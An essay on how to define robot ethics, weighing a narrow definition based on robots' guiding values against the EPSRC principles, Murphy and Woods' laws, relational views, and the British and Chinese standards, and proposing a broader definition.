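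Engineers can prevent some deception by programming a robot not to lie. But if a lonely man grows fond of a robot seal that doesn't speak, and its maker tells him it will be sad without a monthly upgrade, the maker is exploiting him even though the robot has deceived nobody. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) warn that companies could charge attached owners more by claiming that a robot has needs. The attachment may still do the man good. Studies of Paro, a real robot seal, found that it improved elderly people's moods and reduced their stress. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that such companions don't really relieve isolation and that people are deluded about the relationship. A care home has to weigh these considerations before offering anyone a seal.

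Privacy also depends on both the robot and the people around it. Abbo and colleagues found three worries in earlier research: that a robot records bystanders who never agreed to it, intrudes on private spaces by being constantly present, and builds a profile of its user. A robot could turn off its camera when a visitor arrives or a patient undresses. But if the hospital keeps a record of every refused tablet for ten years and then sells it to an insurer, it wrongs the patient long after the robot has finished its work.

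Finally, suppose a boy visiting his grandmother kicks her care robot. The robot's values might determine how it reacts, but not whether the boy did something wrong. In a 2009 study, Gail Melson and colleagues asked children about a live dog and about AIBO, Sony's robot dog; 86% gave the live dog moral standing and 76% gave it to AIBO. The AIBO figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted the answer that it isn't OK to throw AIBO in the garbage as giving it moral standing, and a child might think the same about an expensive computer. Even if a robot has no moral standing, kicking it might be wrong because it could teach the boy to be cruel.

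### Where the wording is ambiguous

The phrase "moral values" doesn't specify whose values. Asaro begins with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people. It could obey its owner, whichever person is more powerful, or whichever makes the more ethical request. He also imagines a robot that dispenses drugs in a hospital. Serving whoever comes first works on a normal day, but in an epidemic the robot may have to compare patients' needs. If engineers build in the hospital's existing policy, the robot will enforce the moral views behind that policy, which patients may dispute.

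Robot ethics should include the question of whose values a robot should follow, even if a definition of the field doesn't answer it. This definition leaves the question out. If robot ethics is whatever set of values guides robots, then people choosing between the hospital's values and the patients' aren't yet doing robot ethics.

"Guiding" is ambiguous too. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whom Abbo and colleagues cite, holds that values both motivate people to act and serve as standards for judging actions. A robot can have one of these functions without the other. Arkin's ethical governor only blocks forbidden actions, so a robot with a governor and no other goals could do nothing and still comply. Winfield's robot acts to keep others from falling into a hole. On a hospital ward, a robot that treats autonomy only as a constraint will stop pressing a patient who refuses, while one that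 also treats it as a reason to act will fetch her glasses so that she can read the leaflet before she decides.

The word "guiding" also makes it unclear where the field ends. If it covers any value the designers had in mind, then concern for health guides a robot arm that stops on contact, and nearly all safety engineering becomes robot ethics. Limiting it to values stated explicitly in the software would exclude robots that learned good conduct from examples.

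It is also unclear whether a robot with bad values has an ethics. A criminal could build a companion robot that puts loyalty to him above everything else and persuades lonely people to hand over their savings. Asaro calls a moral agent immoral if it chooses badly, violates its own ethical system, or follows an illegitimate or substandard one. He calls an agent amoral if it has no such system or makes no choice. By these definitions, an agent can have an ethical system and still be immoral.

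Loyalty is a moral value to many people, including many criminals. If the definition covers any value that someone considers moral, a robot guided by a criminal's loyalty to his gang has a robot ethics, in the sense in which people speak of the ethics of the Mafia. Studying robot ethics would then mean describing a moral code without judging it. If the definition covers only sound values, somebody must first work out which values are sound. That work is surely part of robot ethics, but the definition leaves it out because it isn't a value that guides a robot.

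### The case for the narrow definition

Supporters can reply that the definition identifies a distinct technical task. The psychologist Bertram Malle makes part of this argument in *The rise of robot ethics* (2016). A rescue robot might hear two faint voices under earthquake rubble, a child's and an older adult's, and have to choose which to follow. Malle thinks one of the most important challenges social robots raise is giving them enough moral competence for their work. He divides this competence into moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thought and feeling, decision and action, and communication. An engineer can start working on these problems, unlike "the effect of robots on society".

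If robot ethics is defined too broadly, it may also become hard to distinguish from the ethics of technology in general. Power looms threatened weavers' jobs, phones collect private data, and people argued about building nuclear weapons long before anyone worried about robot soldiers. In 2011 Veruggio and two fellow editors asked whether robotics needs its own ethics or whether general principles are enough. They answered that robots raise new issues that need new cultural and legal tools. However, some of the moral questions a new product raises may already apply to older ones.

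One way to decide whether a question belongs to robot ethics is to ask whether its answer depends on what makes a machine a robot, such as its sensors or body. A patient can leave her phone in a drawer, but a care robot may have to follow her into the bathroom with its sensors on in case she falls, so her privacy there is a question for robot ethics. A dismissed care assistant's redundancy pay doesn't depend on whether a robot or a new type of bed made the job unnecessary, so supporters of the narrow definition are right that it isn't a distinctive question. A more distinctive question is what patients lose when a machine replaces the person who used to wash them.

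Medical ethics also overlaps with debates about privacy and money, yet it remains a distinct field. The technical task already has a name, machine ethics. Malle himself treats it as one part of a larger subject and wants to bring the parts together, because a robot's moral competence might help solve some of the problems people face in using robots. His argument supports making the task an important part of robot ethics, but not the whole field.

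### Rules for people instead of robots

The *Principles of robotics* take nearly the opposite view. Fourteen people from technology, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted them in 2010 at a meeting organised by two British research funders, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The EPSRC principles, as most people call them, address those who design, sell and use robots:

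1. Nobody should design a robot mainly as a weapon, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with people's rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, so their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable people.
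5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues object that Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people, when any law should apply to the humans behind the robots. They would record a registered keeper for every robot, as Britain does for every car but not for every cat. They also deleted a phrase that would have allowed owners to give robots the means to defend themselves, such as electric shocks against thieves.

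Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral danger was companies or governments presenting a robot as responsible for what happens. They could do this by exploiting people's confusion about robots, which are charismatic and which people are eager to identify with. The narrow definition can add to this confusion, because "the robot's values" sounds like something the robot should answer for.

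Critics think the principles treat too many open questions as settled. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) objects that they assume too easily that people know the limits of what future robots could be. In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, Boddington (2016) accepts for the sake of argument that robots aren't responsible, but points out that every robot then replaces a responsible agent with a machine that isn't one. For example, a hospital that replaces a night nurse with a robot loses somebody who could have been ashamed of a mistake, and listing a responsible person on a register doesn't make up for that loss.

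Under the principles, robots still need values to guide them. Boden and colleagues mention a care robot that collects information about a patient day and night, and they want designers to balance the medical benefit against her privacy and her right to refuse treatment. The designers then have to build that balance into the robot. Alan Winfield, who helped write the principles, later built the robot that rescues others from a hole, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

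In 2009, Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, combined both kinds of rule by rewriting Asimov's laws as three laws of responsible robotics. Their First Law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Murphy and Woods thought many researchers fell short of this. In 1995, for example, a university team set out to drive a self-steering car across the United States without all the necessary permits, and officials stopped it in Kansas. Murphy and Woods also wanted robots to carry "black boxes", as aircraft do, so that investigators could see what a robot was doing when something went wrong.

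Their Second Law is that a "robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". A robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to get a superior's confirmation. On a ward, it could let a patient refuse her own tablet but not obey her if she told it to skip her neighbour's. The Third Law lets a robot protect itself if it can hand over control smoothly. A robot that calls a nurse about a refused dose should therefore tell her which drug it was and what the patient said, so she doesn't have to start again.

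Two of these three laws have a robot as their subject, even though Murphy and Woods wanted to focus on people. A robot can't respond to people's roles unless someone has decided how it should treat a patient, a nurse and a visitor. So a definition that mentioned only human conduct would also be too narrow.

### Systems and relationships

Asaro's solution is to treat robots as socio-technical systems, which combine machines, people and institutions. He borrows an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who answered the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" by arguing that people with guns do. Similarly, suppose a robot correctly reports that a patient has missed her insulin, but the hospital has cut its night staff and nobody reads the message for six hours. An engineer who inspected only the robot's values would miss the staffing problem.

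This view makes it easier to see how harm happens, but it could also let everyone blame the system. Asaro therefore starts from legal liability, which already divides responsibility among manufacturers, owners and users. He also warns that institutions use policies to shield employees from responsibility, since they can say they were only following the rules. A hospital could use a robot in the same way, and a definition limited to the robot's values would make this harder to notice.

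The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel question the usual way of deciding how people should treat robots. Most theories begin with a robot's properties, such as whether it is conscious or can suffer, and derive its moral standing from them. On their relational view, standing depends on how people and robots live together. Gunkel argues that nobody can directly observe consciousness in another being, and that people have often used such tests to exclude other people. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, edited by Barfield, Weng and Pagallo, Coeckelbergh develops a relational framework for robots across cultures from ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through other people.

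If residents have named their care robot and say good night to it, the relational view explains why the manager should talk to them before scrapping it, even if the robot feels nothing. The view is less convincing as an account of the robot's own moral standing. A company such as the maker of the robot seal could create the relationship deliberately, and it would be strange if good marketing could give a product moral rights. A hermit with no relationships also clearly has moral standing. Philosophers disagree about this, so a definition of the field shouldn't call robots either mere tools or potential persons.

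### How recent standards and textbooks describe the field

Recent publications mostly describe a wider subject than the narrow definition does. In the Cambridge handbook chapter *Robot Ethics for Interaction with Humanoid, AI-Enabled, and Expressive Robots*, Jessica Barfield (2024) says that the term generally covers ethical problems that occur with robots. This includes all five omitted cases, but it may be too broad. It would also include stealing a robot, which is wrong for the same reasons as stealing a bicycle.

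Højme (2026), in *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI (Five Years Later)*, thinks new developments have made parts of Bartneck's textbook out of date, but still considers it a suitable introduction for lay readers. The title of *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) focuses on responsibility, and its subtitle includes the aim of promoting human agency.

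Britain has had a standard on robot ethics since 2016. According to the trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), the first edition defined ethics as a shared understanding of principles that "constrain and guide human behaviour". This resembles the narrow definition, but refers to humans instead of robots. The standard also discusses an independent program, much like Arkin's governor, that would monitor the ethical results of a robot's actions. It therefore allows for machine ethics even though it defines ethics in terms of human conduct.

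The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices*, covers a robot's whole life cycle and is mainly for designers and managers. It deals with psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, and treats safety features as part of ethical design. On this view, an arm that stops on contact can count as ethically designed, though separate safety standards contain the technical requirements.

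China released its first national framework of standards for humanoid robots on 28 February 2026. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that 120 research institutions, companies and industry users developed it, and that "safety and ethics" is one of its six parts. Readers can't tell from that heading alone whether the ethics concerns the robots' decisions or their makers' conduct. Asaro noticed the same ambiguity in 2006.

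### A better definition

A definition that avoids these problems could be:

> Robot ethics is the study of how people ought to make, use and treat robots, including whether to make them at all, and of what values, if any, should guide what robots do.

The word "should" means that robot ethics includes the question of whether a robot ought to follow the hospital's values or the patient's. It also means that robot ethics can be used to criticise the criminal's loyal robot, rather than treating it as an example of good robot ethics. The words "if any" leave room for the view that robots shouldn't make moral decisions. Values can guide a robot as constraints or as motives, and the definition would still apply if a robot someday chose its own values. The definition doesn't assume that robots can never have moral standing, or that they already do.

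The boundary between robot ethics and the rest of the ethics of technology will stay vague, because many questions depend only partly on the machine being a robot. But in the case of the patient who refuses her tablet, the definition clearly covers what the robot does next, whether a nurse is free to answer its call, and whether the hospital should have bought it.
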